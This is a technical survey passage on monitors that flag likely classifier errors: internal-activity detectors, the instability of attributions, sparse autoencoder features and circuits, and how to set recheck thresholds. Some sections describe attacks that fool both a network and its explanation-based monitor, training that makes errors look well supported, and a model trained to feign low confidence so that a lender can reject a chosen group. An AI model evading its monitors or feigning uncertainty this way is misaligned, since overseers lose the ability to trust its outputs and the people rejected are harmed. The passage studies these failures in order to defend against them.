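Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for the part of a classifier's internal activity that adds information beyond softmax. They compared scores based on the last layer before the output. Used alone, scores that compared an image with training images of its predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than scores that compared it with all training images. Combining the scores with softmax shrank this advantage to about 0.2 points. The class comparison had mostly measured how clearly the image belonged to its class, which softmax already measures.

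Conductance may overlap with softmax as well, since it divides up the chosen output's score, but Shin and Kim did not test it.

Some of the internal activity does add information. In one of their networks, the last layer before the output produces 768 numbers for each image, and softmax confidence reduces these to one. For very small changes, that confidence responds to only one direction among the 768 dimensions. The activity can therefore become unusual in other directions with little effect on confidence. Their detector, CANARY, looks for this in four steps:

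1. It removes the 512 directions in which the activity of correctly classified training images varies most, and keeps what is left, called the residual.
2. It measures the distance from the new image's residual to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. It compares this distance and the softmax probability with those of correctly classified validation images. This gives two values between 0 and 1, *s_r* for the residual and *s_m* for softmax, with low values for unusual images.
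4. It combines them as *S* = *w* ln *s_m* + (1 − *w*) ln *s_r*, with the weight *w* chosen on validation images. A lower *S* is more suspicious.

Suppose *w* is 0.8 and two images both have an *s_m* of 0.6. The first has an ordinary residual, with an *s_r* of 0.5, so its combined score is −0.55. The second has a very unusual residual, with an *s_r* of 0.01, so its combined score is −1.33. CANARY would flag the second image first, although their softmax scores are equal.

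Shin and Kim tested 385 combinations of a network with altered or unfamiliar images. By their main measure, CANARY matched or beat softmax at ranking decisions in 382 of them, though the gains could be very small. In a comparison of two versions of the same network, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.42 percentage points for the version with less reliable softmax confidence and by 0.08 points for the other. It helped most on natural changes, such as artistic renderings of familiar objects.

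This result supports using internal activity, but not feature strength in particular. A large residual, like a lack of similar neighbours, shows that the activity is unusual, but not that the supporting features are weak.

### Errors with strong, steady support

A network can learn something false as thoroughly as something true. A language model whose training text often repeats a myth may develop strong features for the myth and make a stable error, giving the same wrong answer every time.

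In Arana and colleagues' data, 40 of the 101 errors were the same in all five runs and so had zero entropy. Because 381 correct decisions also had zero entropy, no entropy threshold could separate them from these errors. Arana and colleagues attribute the 40 errors to systematic misconceptions rather than uncertainty.

Some of the 40 errors may be less stable than they look, because five runs is a small sample. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of giving it five times in a row, but only about a 1% chance of giving it 20 times in a row. More runs would therefore expose some of these errors, but not those where the model almost always makes the same mistake.

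Spurious cues cause similar errors in other kinds of network. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) examined four systems that look for malicious software or vulnerable code. In all four, features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the decisions. For example, the decisions of a system that detects malicious PDF documents depended partly on the number of "trailer" sections in a document, which is a poor indicator of malice.

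The same system relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and about 6% of the harmless ones. This cue is more reasonable, but a harmless form with a lot of JavaScript could still activate the usual features for "malicious" at full strength and lead to a wrong answer. The system was right on 99.4% of its test documents, so it must also have used other evidence. The risk is greater with documents from a new source, where harmless files might contain JavaScript much more often.

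Other measures of support can miss the same errors. Conductance would show the usual features at their usual strength. Networks retrained on the same documents would probably learn the same cue and make the same decision, and the nearest training examples would mostly share the cue and the label. A monitor could expose the error by removing the JavaScript and checking whether the decision changes, but its designer would first have to suspect that JavaScript was the problem.

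### When the measurement varies but the decision does not

A monitor can also raise false alarms because its measurement is unreliable. In *false instability*, the measured support changes while the decision stays the same. Attributions, sparse autoencoder features and circuits can all vary this way, for different reasons.

**Attributions.** SHAP, a popular attribution method, blanks out random parts of an input many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. Each run draws a new random sample, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Warnecke and colleagues ran several methods three times on the same inputs and compared the features that each run ranked highest. For the PDF system, two runs of SHAP shared only 41% of their top ten features on average. The network and the documents didn't change between runs, so all of this variation came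 from SHAP.

Integrated gradients and simple gradients use no random sampling, so each method picked the same top features every time it was run. But a repeatable method can still pick features that have little effect on the network's output. Warnecke and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features one after another and measured how far the network's score fell. For a system that examines Android programs, the average remaining score was 0.50 with integrated gradients and 0.86 with simple gradients, so the features that simple gradients picked mattered less to the score.

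In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (1 means the two directions are identical). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly all runs or almost none.

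The share of features that recur across separately trained autoencoders depends heavily on how the autoencoders are trained. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three settings on a small language model. When each autoencoder could use 64 features at a time, about 64% of features recurred in all three. When it could use 256, only about 3% did, partly because most features were rarely or never active.

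A monitor normally uses one fixed autoencoder, so this variation doesn't make its readings change from one decision to the next. But another autoencoder, trained equally well, could have flagged different decisions. Lim and colleagues offer a low-compute way to avoid the least reliable features. They used six statistics of a single autoencoder to predict which features would recur, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how closely other features in the same autoencoder surrounded a feature, and crowded features recurred more often.

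Gerasimov and colleagues argue that features that fail to recur aren't just noise. Different autoencoders may use different directions to describe the same subspace, or set of possible activity patterns. Suppose a layer's activity is (3, 4), and the score of the chosen output is the sum of the two numbers. One autoencoder uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contribute 3 and 4. Another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its first feature has an activation of 5 and contributes 5 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 7, while its second contributes nothing. The feature strengths differ, but the total support is 7 either way. A monitor that measured the contribution of the whole subspace would avoid this false instability.

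The evidence for shared subspaces is fairly good. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one autoencoder worked about as well on another. But the subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so some overlap would occur by chance. The unstable features also have little effect individually. Removing many of them changed GPT-2's predictions less than removing far fewer stable ones. A monitor could therefore ignore most of them, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not test whether either kind of feature helps to detect errors.

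In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether researchers would find the same circuit if they used a slightly different sample of prompts. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 25 connections that share 18 have an index of 18/32, or 0.56. The index averaged 0.561 when they resampled the prompts across three language models and three simple tasks. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

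Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. In one task, two sets of settings produced circuits that barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%. A monitor built on either circuit would therefore miss support that runs through the other.

However, some variation between inputs is real. When Méloux and colleagues calculated each connection's effect exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. The model evidently uses a connection more on some inputs than on others, and a monitor should detect this. With a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so much of the variation a monitor recorded could come from the approximation.

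### Could unstable explanations still be a warning?

In *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, Breeden (2025) argues that unstable explanations often reflect uncertainty in the decision itself. In his main example, a loan applicant is close to the boundary between approval and rejection, so a small change in income could change both the decision and the reasons for it. He concludes that a lender should first check whether the model has a usable forecast, and ask for an explanation only if it does.

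This argument doesn't apply to the variation that Warnecke and colleagues found, because they ran SHAP on identical inputs. A monitor can separate the two causes by repeating the attribution on an unchanged input and then on slightly altered versions of it. If the explanations vary much more across the altered versions, the extra variation comes from the network's response to the changes.

Even then, the explanation may add little information beyond the output. The output already shows when an applicant is close to the decision boundary, because the margin is small. Breeden's uncertainty measures describe how irregularly the model's output changes around an input, not how often the model is wrong there, so a link between these measures and unstable explanations wouldn't show that unstable explanations predict errors.

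### Unfamiliar inputs

Internal signals have a clearer advantage when an input belongs to a class absent from the network's training data. Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal activity for an image is from its typical activity on training images, relative to the usual variation in each direction. The table shows the error rate among accepted decisions, averaged over all possible thresholds, for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs.

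| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The internal distance did better on new classes from the two collections of everyday photographs, but much worse on new subtypes. This is probably because a new subtype can produce unusual activity inside the network even when the network classifies it correctly, as may happen when a network that learned "bear" from brown bears sees a polar bear. A monitor that flags everything unfamiliar would then raise many false alarms.

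A wrong answer can also look well supported. An unfamiliar striped animal, for example, might strongly activate the features that usually support "zebra".

A shift can also change the measurements without affecting the decisions. If a hospital's new scanner produces fainter images, every supporting feature might contribute 20% less while the ranking of the outputs stays the same. A monitor calibrated on the old scanner's images would then register weak support for many correct decisions.

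### Inputs designed to mislead the monitor

An attacker may try to fool both the network and its monitor. Warnecke and colleagues review earlier work in which researchers altered inputs so that a network misclassified them while the explanation stayed close to the original. Other researchers changed the explanation without changing the decision. The first kind of attack could hide an error from a monitor that checks explanations, and the second could cause many false alarms.

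These attacks are harder to carry out on programs than on photographs, because a small change can stop a program from working, and some require access to the network's weights. Warnecke and colleagues still conclude that none of the six explanation methods they studied is robust, although they relied on published attacks rather than testing new ones. A monitor that detects attacks aimed only at the network may therefore fail against an attacker who knows how the monitor works.

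### Training against the trigger score

If wrong decisions tend to have suspicious trigger scores, developers can unintentionally weaken the monitor by training the network to produce fewer such scores. This training could correct the errors, but it could also make the same wrong answers look better supported. A penalty on the trigger score rewards both results equally.

Suppose a network makes 100 errors on a set of test inputs and its monitor flags 60 of them. After training against the trigger score, the network makes 90 errors and the monitor flags 20. The network has become more accurate, but unflagged errors have risen from 40 to 70. A developer who looked only at the number of flags would greatly overestimate the improvement.

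This could happen with any of the scores. A penalty on the label change rate could train a network to keep the same answer when its weights change slightly, whether or not the answer is right. A penalty on answer entropy could train a language model to repeat one wrong answer instead of giving several different ones. Developers can also create this pressure indirectly, for example by training several versions of a network and repeatedly choosing the one with the fewest flags.

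It is unclear how quickly a score would lose its value if a network were trained against it, since Wu et al. and Zhao et al. tested their detectors on networks without such training. Developers can reduce the risk by not using the trigger score to train the network or to choose between versions of it. After each round of training, they can also use new labelled examples to measure what share of errors the monitor still catches.

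## Where should the threshold for a recheck be set?

A trigger score ranks decisions by how suspicious they look, but it doesn't determine how many of them to recheck. If the threshold is too high, many errors go through unchecked. If it is too low, the system spends effort rechecking correct decisions and may make some of them wrong. The best setting depends on how likely a decision is to be wrong, how well the recheck works and how much effort it takes.

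### When a recheck pays

Let *q* be the chance that a decision with a given trigger score is wrong. Let *r* be the repair rate, *b* the damage rate, *c* the cost of a recheck and *V* the value of a correct answer. The chance that a recheck repairs an error is *qr*, and the chance that it spoils a correct decision is (1 − *q*)*b*. The expected gain is therefore

gain = *V*[*qr* − (1 − *q*)*b*] − *c*

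The gain is positive, and the recheck pays, when

*q* > (*c*/*V* + *b*) / (*r* + *b*)

Suppose a recheck uses no extra resources, corrects half of the wrong decisions and makes a tenth of the right ones wrong. A recheck is then worthwhile if the decision's chance of being wrong is above 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%. The two recheck rates are assumptions, not measurements.

In the tests by Arana and colleagues, a language model's decisions were wrong 61.6% of the time when its five answers differed and 9.5% of the time when they agreed. At the assumed rates, a recheck would gain an average of about 0.27 correct answers per disputed decision and lose about 0.04 per unanimous one. Rechecking only the 99 disputed decisions would gain about 27 correct answers, while rechecking all 520 decisions would gain about 9.

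The damage rate matters a great deal because the network's decisions are usually right. With a repair rate of 0.5, the threshold is about 4% if the damage rate is 0.02 and 37.5% if it is 0.3. A recheck gains at most *rV* on average, even when the decision is certainly wrong, so a recheck that costs more than this is never worthwhile.

Most trigger scores can't be used directly in the rule, because it requires a probability of error and they aren't one. A label change rate of 0.4, for example, doesn't mean the decision has a 40% chance of being wrong. A developer can estimate *q* by collecting labelled decisions with similar scores and counting how many are wrong. The repair and damage rates should also come from decisions with similar scores, since an error that a model makes every time may be harder to repair than one it makes occasionally.

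The threshold also depends on how harmful each error is. Rabanser gives the example of medical tests, where missing a disease is often much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. If *R* is the value of a repair and *D* is the harm from damage, the threshold becomes (*c* + *bD*) / (*rR* + *bD*). Suppose a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false diagnosis, *c* is 0, and the repair and damage rates are the same as before. For a patient the network classifies as healthy, *R* is 10 and *D* is 1, so the threshold is about 2%. For a patient it classifies as ill, *R* is 1 and *D* is 10, so the threshold is about 67%.

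### Chow's rule for abstention

This rule extends an older one for systems that can decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way for such a system to trade errors against rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, in Chow's cost model, the system should abstain when answering has a higher expected cost than abstaining. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.2, it should abstain whenever *q* is above 0.2.

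Chow's rule is the recheck rule with a repair rate of 1 and a damage rate of 0, which gives a threshold of *c*/*V*. It therefore suits a system that passes difficult cases to an expert who is never wrong. A less reliable recheck needs a higher threshold. If *c*/*V* is 0.2, a recheck that repairs 80% of errors and damages 5% of correct decisions needs a threshold of 0.25/0.85, about 29%.

Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the share of inputs rejected at each threshold. For example, a decision exactly at a threshold of 0.2 has a 20% chance of being wrong. If lowering the threshold slightly from there rejects another 1% of all inputs, about a fifth of those decisions are errors, or 0.2% of all inputs. Adding up these errors over all thresholds gives the error rate without labelled examples, provided the probabilities are accurate.

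*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when a network's probabilities are inaccurate, as they often are. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Suppose a network assigns a 10% chance of error to both a "cat" decision and a "dog" decision, but "cat" decisions with this score are wrong 10% of the time and "dog" decisions 25% of the time. With a break-even point of 17%, only the "dog" decision should be rechecked, but a single threshold on the network's probability would send either both decisions or neither to a recheck.

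Setting a separate threshold for each class requires many more labelled errors than setting one threshold for all classes. The network that Wu and colleagues tested on 100 classes made 556 errors on 5,000 images, an average of fewer than six per class, which is too few to set 100 thresholds reliably.

### Three thresholds for one detector

Wu and colleagues report results for their combined detector at three thresholds. The table applies the assumed repair rate of 0.5 and damage rate of 0.1 to each, again with no cost. At the loose threshold, the detector caught 99.5% of errors but cleared only 43% of correct predictions. The table's figures for that threshold are approximate because the paper gives only these percentages.

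| Threshold | Images flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Flagged images that are wrong | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 430 | 310 | 120 | 72% | 143 |
| Balanced | 1,125 | 495 | 630 | 44% | 185 |
| Loose | 3,086 | 553 | 2,533 | 18% | 23 |
| Recheck everything | 5,000 | 556 | 4,444 | 11% | −166 |

The balanced threshold gives the largest gain of the three. Moving from strict to balanced flags 695 more images. The network got 27% of these wrong, which is above the break-even point of 17%, so rechecking them is worthwhile. Moving from balanced to loose flags another 1,961 images, but the network got only 58 (3%) of these wrong, and rechecking them loses about 161 correct answers. The error rate among all images flagged at the loose threshold is still 18%, just above break-even, but this is misleading because it includes the images that the balanced threshold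 already flags. A developer should therefore compare the break-even point with the error rate among the decisions that a looser threshold would add, not among all flagged decisions.

A more harmful recheck needs a stricter threshold. At a damage rate of 0.4, rechecking no longer helps at the balanced threshold, but it would still gain 107 correct answers at the strict one.

If specialists never made mistakes, the only drawback of rechecking would be the time it takes them. At the strict threshold, they would check about 1.4 images for each error found. Moving from strict to balanced would take about 3.8 checks for each additional error found, and moving from balanced to loose about 34. The loose threshold could still make sense if a missed error were extremely harmful.

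Wu and colleagues chose the balanced threshold so that the detector would correctly identify about the same share of right predictions as of wrong ones on validation images. This makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't account for the resources a recheck uses or how many errors it corrects. The balanced threshold was the best choice in this example only because of the assumed rates.

The detector also raised more false alarms on new images. The strict threshold flagged 1.8% of correct predictions on the validation images and 2.7% on the test images. The difference was larger for the 50-class network, where false alarms from conductance alone rose from 12.7% to 18.0%. That network was also more accurate on the validation images (98.1%) than on the test images (93.0%). The validation images came from ImageNet's original training set, so if the starting network was pretrained on ImageNet,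 as is common, its training data probably included them. A developer should set the threshold using images that the network has never been trained on.

### Why many thresholds can give the same result

Arana and colleagues had the language model answer only if the entropy of its five answers was at or below a threshold. For every threshold they tried from 0 to 0.5, the model answered 81.0% of prompts and was right on 90.5% of those. At 0.6, it answered 94.2% and was right on 84.2% of those. They conclude that any threshold below 0.6 works without careful tuning.

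The results stay the same up to 0.5 because, with five answers, the smallest entropy above zero comes from a split of four to one:

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.5004

No prompt can have an entropy between 0 and 0.5004, so every threshold in that range flags the same decisions. The claim about any threshold below 0.6 is slightly wrong, because a threshold of 0.55 would give the same result as 0.6. The plateau comes from the number of samples and doesn't show that the method is insensitive to its threshold.

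The smallest entropy above zero is 0.325 with ten answers, when they split nine to one, and 0.199 with twenty. A threshold of 0.4 flags every disagreement among five answers but misses a nine-to-one split among ten. Anyone who increases the number of answers therefore needs to choose the threshold again.

The published percentages also allow an estimate of the error rate for each kind of split. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 69 decisions with a four-to-one split, and a little over half of these were wrong. This error rate is far above the 17% break-even point in the example, so a recheck should include them. The rate could be lower on ordinary questions, because these figures include the constraint prompts, for which Arana and colleagues measured disagreement about whether the answer was correct.

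### Working within a fixed budget

When staff or computing time limits the number of rechecks, the simplest approach is to recheck the most suspicious decisions until that time runs out, as Opoku and Banahene did when they sent the most suspicious 30% of predictions to review. A clinic with time to check 430 of every 5,000 images would use Wu and colleagues' strict threshold, even if a looser one would catch more errors.

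With a fixed budget, only the order of the scores determines which decisions are rechecked, so making the scores more accurate as probabilities may not help. Rabanser points out that many calibration methods preserve this order. With a budget of 430 images, the monitor would therefore select the same 430 before and after such a calibration. Catching more errors with the same budget requires a score that ranks decisions better.

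Ranking decisions by their chance of error is best only if the recheck works equally well on all of them. For example, if one decision has an 80% chance of being wrong and a recheck repairs 10% of such errors, the expected gain is 0.08, ignoring the chance that a recheck makes a correct decision wrong. If another has a 40% chance of being wrong and a recheck repairs 60% of such errors, the expected gain is 0.24, so the second decision should be rechecked first.

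A budget also doesn't adapt to the number of errors. A system that always rechecks 5% of decisions will do so whether 1% or 30% of the day's decisions are wrong. It should stop early if the remaining decisions fall below the break-even point, and a day with many suspicious decisions may justify asking for more staff.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Measuring the label change rate usually takes a fixed number of altered networks, such as the 100 that Wu and colleagues used. But if the first 20 all give the same label as the original, the other 80 will probably make little difference. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* describes a detector that runs the altered networks one at a time and stops when it has enough evidence.

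The designer chooses a threshold for the label change rate, a small range around it within which either verdict is acceptable, and the allowed chance of each kind of mistake. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the range runs from 0.1 to 0.3. The standard test of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how well rates of 0.3 and 0.1 explain the results so far. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each altered network:

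- If the label changes, it multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1, or 3.
- If the label stays the same, it multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

With a 5% chance allowed for each kind of mistake, the test flags the decision when the ratio reaches 19 and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Three changed labels in a row are enough to flag a decision, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is above 19, and twelve unchanged labels in a row are enough to clear it. A decision with a label change rate close to 0.2 takes longer.

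The published detector needed an average of 74.1 altered networks for handwritten digits and caught 96.4% of adversarial samples. For CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 86.1 and caught 90.6%. Both averages are only modestly lower than a fixed 100. Arana and colleagues suggest early stopping for language models too, though it would save less with only five runs.

The error limits in this test apply to the chance of misjudging whether the label change rate is above or below the threshold, not to the chance that the decision itself is wrong. A wrong decision whose label never changes would pass after twelve networks, just as a correct one would.

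### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Some users want a guarantee that, for example, no more than 2% of unflagged decisions are wrong. Researchers who study abstention, or *selective classification*, call this error rate the *selective risk* and the share of inputs that the classifier answers the *coverage*. To set a threshold with such a guarantee, a developer counts errors on labelled examples and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

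At Wu and colleagues' balanced threshold, 61 of the 3,875 unflagged test predictions were wrong, or 1.6%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates exact limits for a proportion, gives an upper limit of about 2% for the true error rate, with 95% confidence. This limit is valid because Wu and colleagues chose the threshold on other images. It covers only unflagged decisions, so overall accuracy could still fall if the recheck changes many correct flagged decisions to wrong ones.

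Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, set a guaranteed threshold for instability rather than error. Their system predicts an organisation's email security score from up to 40 security checks. It uses decision trees, but the threshold could be set the same way for a neural network. A prediction counts as unstable if it moves by more than 2 points out of 100 when the model can use only 18 of the checks. A second model estimates the chance of this, and the system accepts a prediction if the estimate is low enough.

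Hanad and colleagues looked for the threshold that accepted the most predictions while keeping the Clopper–Pearson limit on the share of unstable ones below a target. No threshold met a target of 5% or 10%. The system accepted 16.3% of test cases with a target of 15%, and 89.4% with a target of 30%.

The small amount of data probably made the strict targets harder to meet. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 104 cases, and the set used to choose the threshold was about the same size. Even if no accepted predictions were unstable, it would take 59 accepted predictions to show with 95% confidence that the true rate of instability among them was below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

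The guarantee may also be weaker than it appears. A 95% limit is valid for one threshold chosen in advance, but Hanad and colleagues tried many and kept the most generous one that passed. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, and they describe no correction for this. Some results are also hard to reconcile. Accepting 89.4% of cases with no more than 30% of those unstable is possible only if at most about 37% of all cases are unstable, but in another experiment with the same restriction to 18 checks, 69% of predictions were unstable.

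A guarantee of stability is also weak evidence of accuracy. When Hanad and colleagues used the system to predict the effect of a security improvement, the accepted predictions were off by 6.9 points on average and the others by 9.4. The instability estimate was useful, but the accepted predictions still had large errors.

*Conformal prediction* gives each input a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A system can recheck an input whenever its set contains more than one label. But the 95% applies to all inputs together, so the error rate among inputs with a single label can be higher than 5%. Suppose 700 of 1,000 inputs get a single label, and 50 of the 1,000 sets lack the right label. If all 50 are among the 700, 7.1% of the unflagged decisions are wrong, even though 95% of all the sets contain the right label.

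These guarantees all assume that future inputs resemble the labelled examples. The bounds for selective classification usually require both to be independent samples from the same source. Conformal methods require only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. If a hospital sets its threshold using last year's scans and then buys a new scanner, neither assumption holds. Hanad and colleagues acknowledge that changes over time could invalidate their guarantee too.

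### Learning when to reject

A developer can also train a system to decide which inputs to reject. Rabanser describes SelectiveNet, a 2019 method that trains a classifier and a rejection function together. The developer chooses a target coverage, and training minimises

(average loss, counting only accepted inputs) / coverage + λ × max(0, target − coverage)²

Dividing by the coverage gives the average loss per accepted input, so the network can't improve its score just by accepting fewer inputs. The second term penalises the network when coverage falls below the target. If the target is 80% and the network accepts 70%, the penalty is 0.01λ, while accepting 85% carries no penalty. Another part of the network trains on every input, including rejected ones. Rabanser's main objection to methods like this is that they change the network's design or training, so a developer can't simply add them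 to an existing network.

Training a separate rejection model avoids this problem. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues) averages the predictions of three or five networks that classify medical images. It then trains a small network to predict whether the average is wrong, using two numbers: the highest average probability and the entropy of the average probabilities (which the paper calls disagreement).

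However, the entropy of the average doesn't really measure disagreement. If two networks both give 50% to each of two classes, their average is 50:50. It is also 50:50 if each network is certain of a different class, so the rejection model receives the same numbers in both cases. With only two classes, the highest probability determines the entropy, so the entropy adds no information.

This makes some of the reported gains hard to explain. On one set of head scans, which apparently has two classes, the error rate averaged over all thresholds fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images, so a few images could account for much of the difference.

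Nguyen Hong and colleagues choose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of penalties for falling short of a target accuracy, missing a target rejection rate and giving inaccurate probabilities. They aimed for 99% accuracy on accepted images and a rejection rate of 5%. If the first two penalties have equal weight and the third is ignored, a threshold that gives 98% accuracy and rejects 5% of images has a penalty of 0.01, while one that gives 99% accuracy and rejects 8% has a penalty of 0.03. The method would select the first, even though it misses the accuracy target. It would also penalise a threshold that reached 99% accuracy while rejecting only 2% of images.

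The targets are therefore preferences rather than guarantees. With five networks, accuracy on accepted images reached 99% on three of the six collections for which the paper lists full results. On the other three it was 98.9%, 95.4% and 92.9%.

A dishonest operator can also misuse rejection. Rabanser shows how to train a model to give low confidence scores for a chosen group of people while remaining accurate overall. A lender could use this to turn applicants away under the pretence of caution. Rabanser's defence checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, since deliberately lowered confidence will fall below its accuracy.

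### Resetting the threshold after a change

A threshold can become too loose when the network improves, even if the detector performs exactly as before. At Wu and colleagues' balanced threshold, 44% of flagged predictions were wrong. Suppose a better network is wrong on only 2% of images, instead of 11%, and the detector still flags 89% of wrong predictions and 14% of correct ones. Then 11% of flagged predictions would be wrong, which is below the 17% break-even point. On 5,000 images, the recheck would repair about 45 errors but damage about 69 correct predictions, so the better network needs a stricter threshold.

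The scores can also change with the monitor's settings. In the CIFAR-10 tests of the label change rate, images the network labelled wrongly had an average rate of 40% with 0.7% of neurons altered and 18% with 0.3% altered, so a threshold of 20% would miss many more errors at the lower setting. Updating the network could shift the scores in a similar way, even if the settings stay the same.

Rabanser notes that confidence estimates can become unreliable when the data change, so a system may reject too many inputs or accept ones it can't handle. A sudden rise in flags can reveal this problem without labels, but a steady number of flags doesn't prove that the threshold still works. The network could be making more errors with stable internal support, which the monitor doesn't flag.

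To detect those errors, someone has to check a random sample of unflagged decisions as well as the flagged ones. If 10 of 500 sampled decisions are wrong, the error rate among unflagged decisions is about 2%. By checking which flagged decisions were right before and after the recheck, the developer can update the repair and damage rates and recalculate the break-even point. The developer also needs to recalculate it when the recheck method changes, even if the network and its inputs haven't.

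## What must a recheck change, and does it help classifiers?

A trained classifier is usually deterministic, so running it again on the same photograph gives the same answer, apart from occasional rounding differences. A recheck can give a different answer only if it changes the input, the computation, the evaluator or the evidence. For example, it could crop the photograph differently, repeat a rough calculation more precisely, have another network or a person classify it, or use a second photograph.

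The new answer also has to be right often enough on the inputs where the first was wrong. This depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

### Why independence matters

Suppose three evaluators choose between two answers and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

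A majority vote can be less accurate than a single evaluator. Suppose three evaluators are all right on 55% of inputs, and only one is right on each remaining input, with each evaluator right on a third of them. Each evaluator is then right on 70% of inputs, but the majority is right on only 55%.

Flagged decisions make voting riskier because they tend to be difficult. If each of three independent evaluators is right on only 40% of the flagged decisions, their majority is right on 35.2%. (With many classes, the wrong votes may split between several labels, which gives the right label a better chance.)

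When two answers conflict, neither has a majority, so the system needs another rule. It can let the second answer replace the first, get a third answer or average the probabilities. If one network gives "cat" 55% and "dog" 45%, and another gives them 10% and 90%, the average is 67.5% for "dog". Averaging gives more influence to the more confident network, which helps only if its confidence is justified.

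### Voting over altered images

*Test-time augmentation* runs one network on several altered copies of an image, such as crops and mirror images, and usually averages the probabilities. The copies change which parts of the image the network receives and at what size, so this can correct a mistake caused by an unlucky crop, even though the copies contain no new evidence about the object.

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, made 30 copies of each image by combining mirroring, five crops and three zoom levels. Averaging the network's outputs across these copies improved accuracy by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points in all ten combinations of network and dataset tested.

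Rechecking produced these gains despite making many correct labels wrong. For ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.4% to 71.0%, but when rechecking changed a label, the new label was wrong a little over a third of the time. If every change was either from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the repair rate was about 11% and the damage rate about 2.5%. Computing time aside, rechecking at those rates is worthwhile when a decision has more than about a 19% chance of being wrong. This network was wrong on 31% of images, so rechecking all of them helped. For a network that was wrong on only 5%, the same rates would lower accuracy by nearly two points.

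Averaging over crops causes systematic errors. Crops give more weight to small or off-centre objects, so averaging changed one correct "palace" label to "dome". On Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs, crops helped the classifier recognise roses, whose petal texture survives cropping. They made bougainvilleas harder to recognise, probably because many crops missed the small white part that distinguishes the flower. Adding more crops of the same kind won't remove this bias, because they all share it.

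A better rule for combining conflicting predictions can help. Shanmugam and colleagues used labelled images to learn how much weight to give each kind of copy, sometimes with separate weights for each class. For one small network on Flowers-102, accuracy was 90.3% with no copies, 90.5% with a plain average and 92.6% with learned weights. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, learned weights made almost no difference.

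Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found much worse results on medical images only 28 pixels wide. Averaging over 50 altered copies of each image lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. ResNet-18 fell from 87.0% to 55.4% on images of bowel tissue. The one improvement was also with ResNet-18, from 74.2% to 75.8% on images of skin lesions.

Training probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Shanmugam and colleagues used networks trained on mirrored and cropped images, whereas the medical study used networks trained on unaltered ones. A small rotation also changes a larger share of the detail in a tiny image.

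Medeiros attributes much of the loss to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activity using averages recorded during training. Altered images shift the activity, so the recorded averages no longer fit. But two simpler models without this step also lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on images of blood cells, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause. Recomputing the averages from altered images nearly removed ResNet-18's loss on the blood cells but worsened results on bowel tissue.

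The paper's detailed results show the harm partly shrinking as more copies are used, although its abstract describes the harm as growing with the number of copies. On bowel tissue, ResNet-18 lost up to 43 points when one altered copy replaced the original and 31.6 points when 50 copies did. Averaging removes mistakes that vary from copy to copy but not those they share. Majority voting and weighting by confidence gave similar results to plain averaging, as expected if most votes were wrong in the same way.

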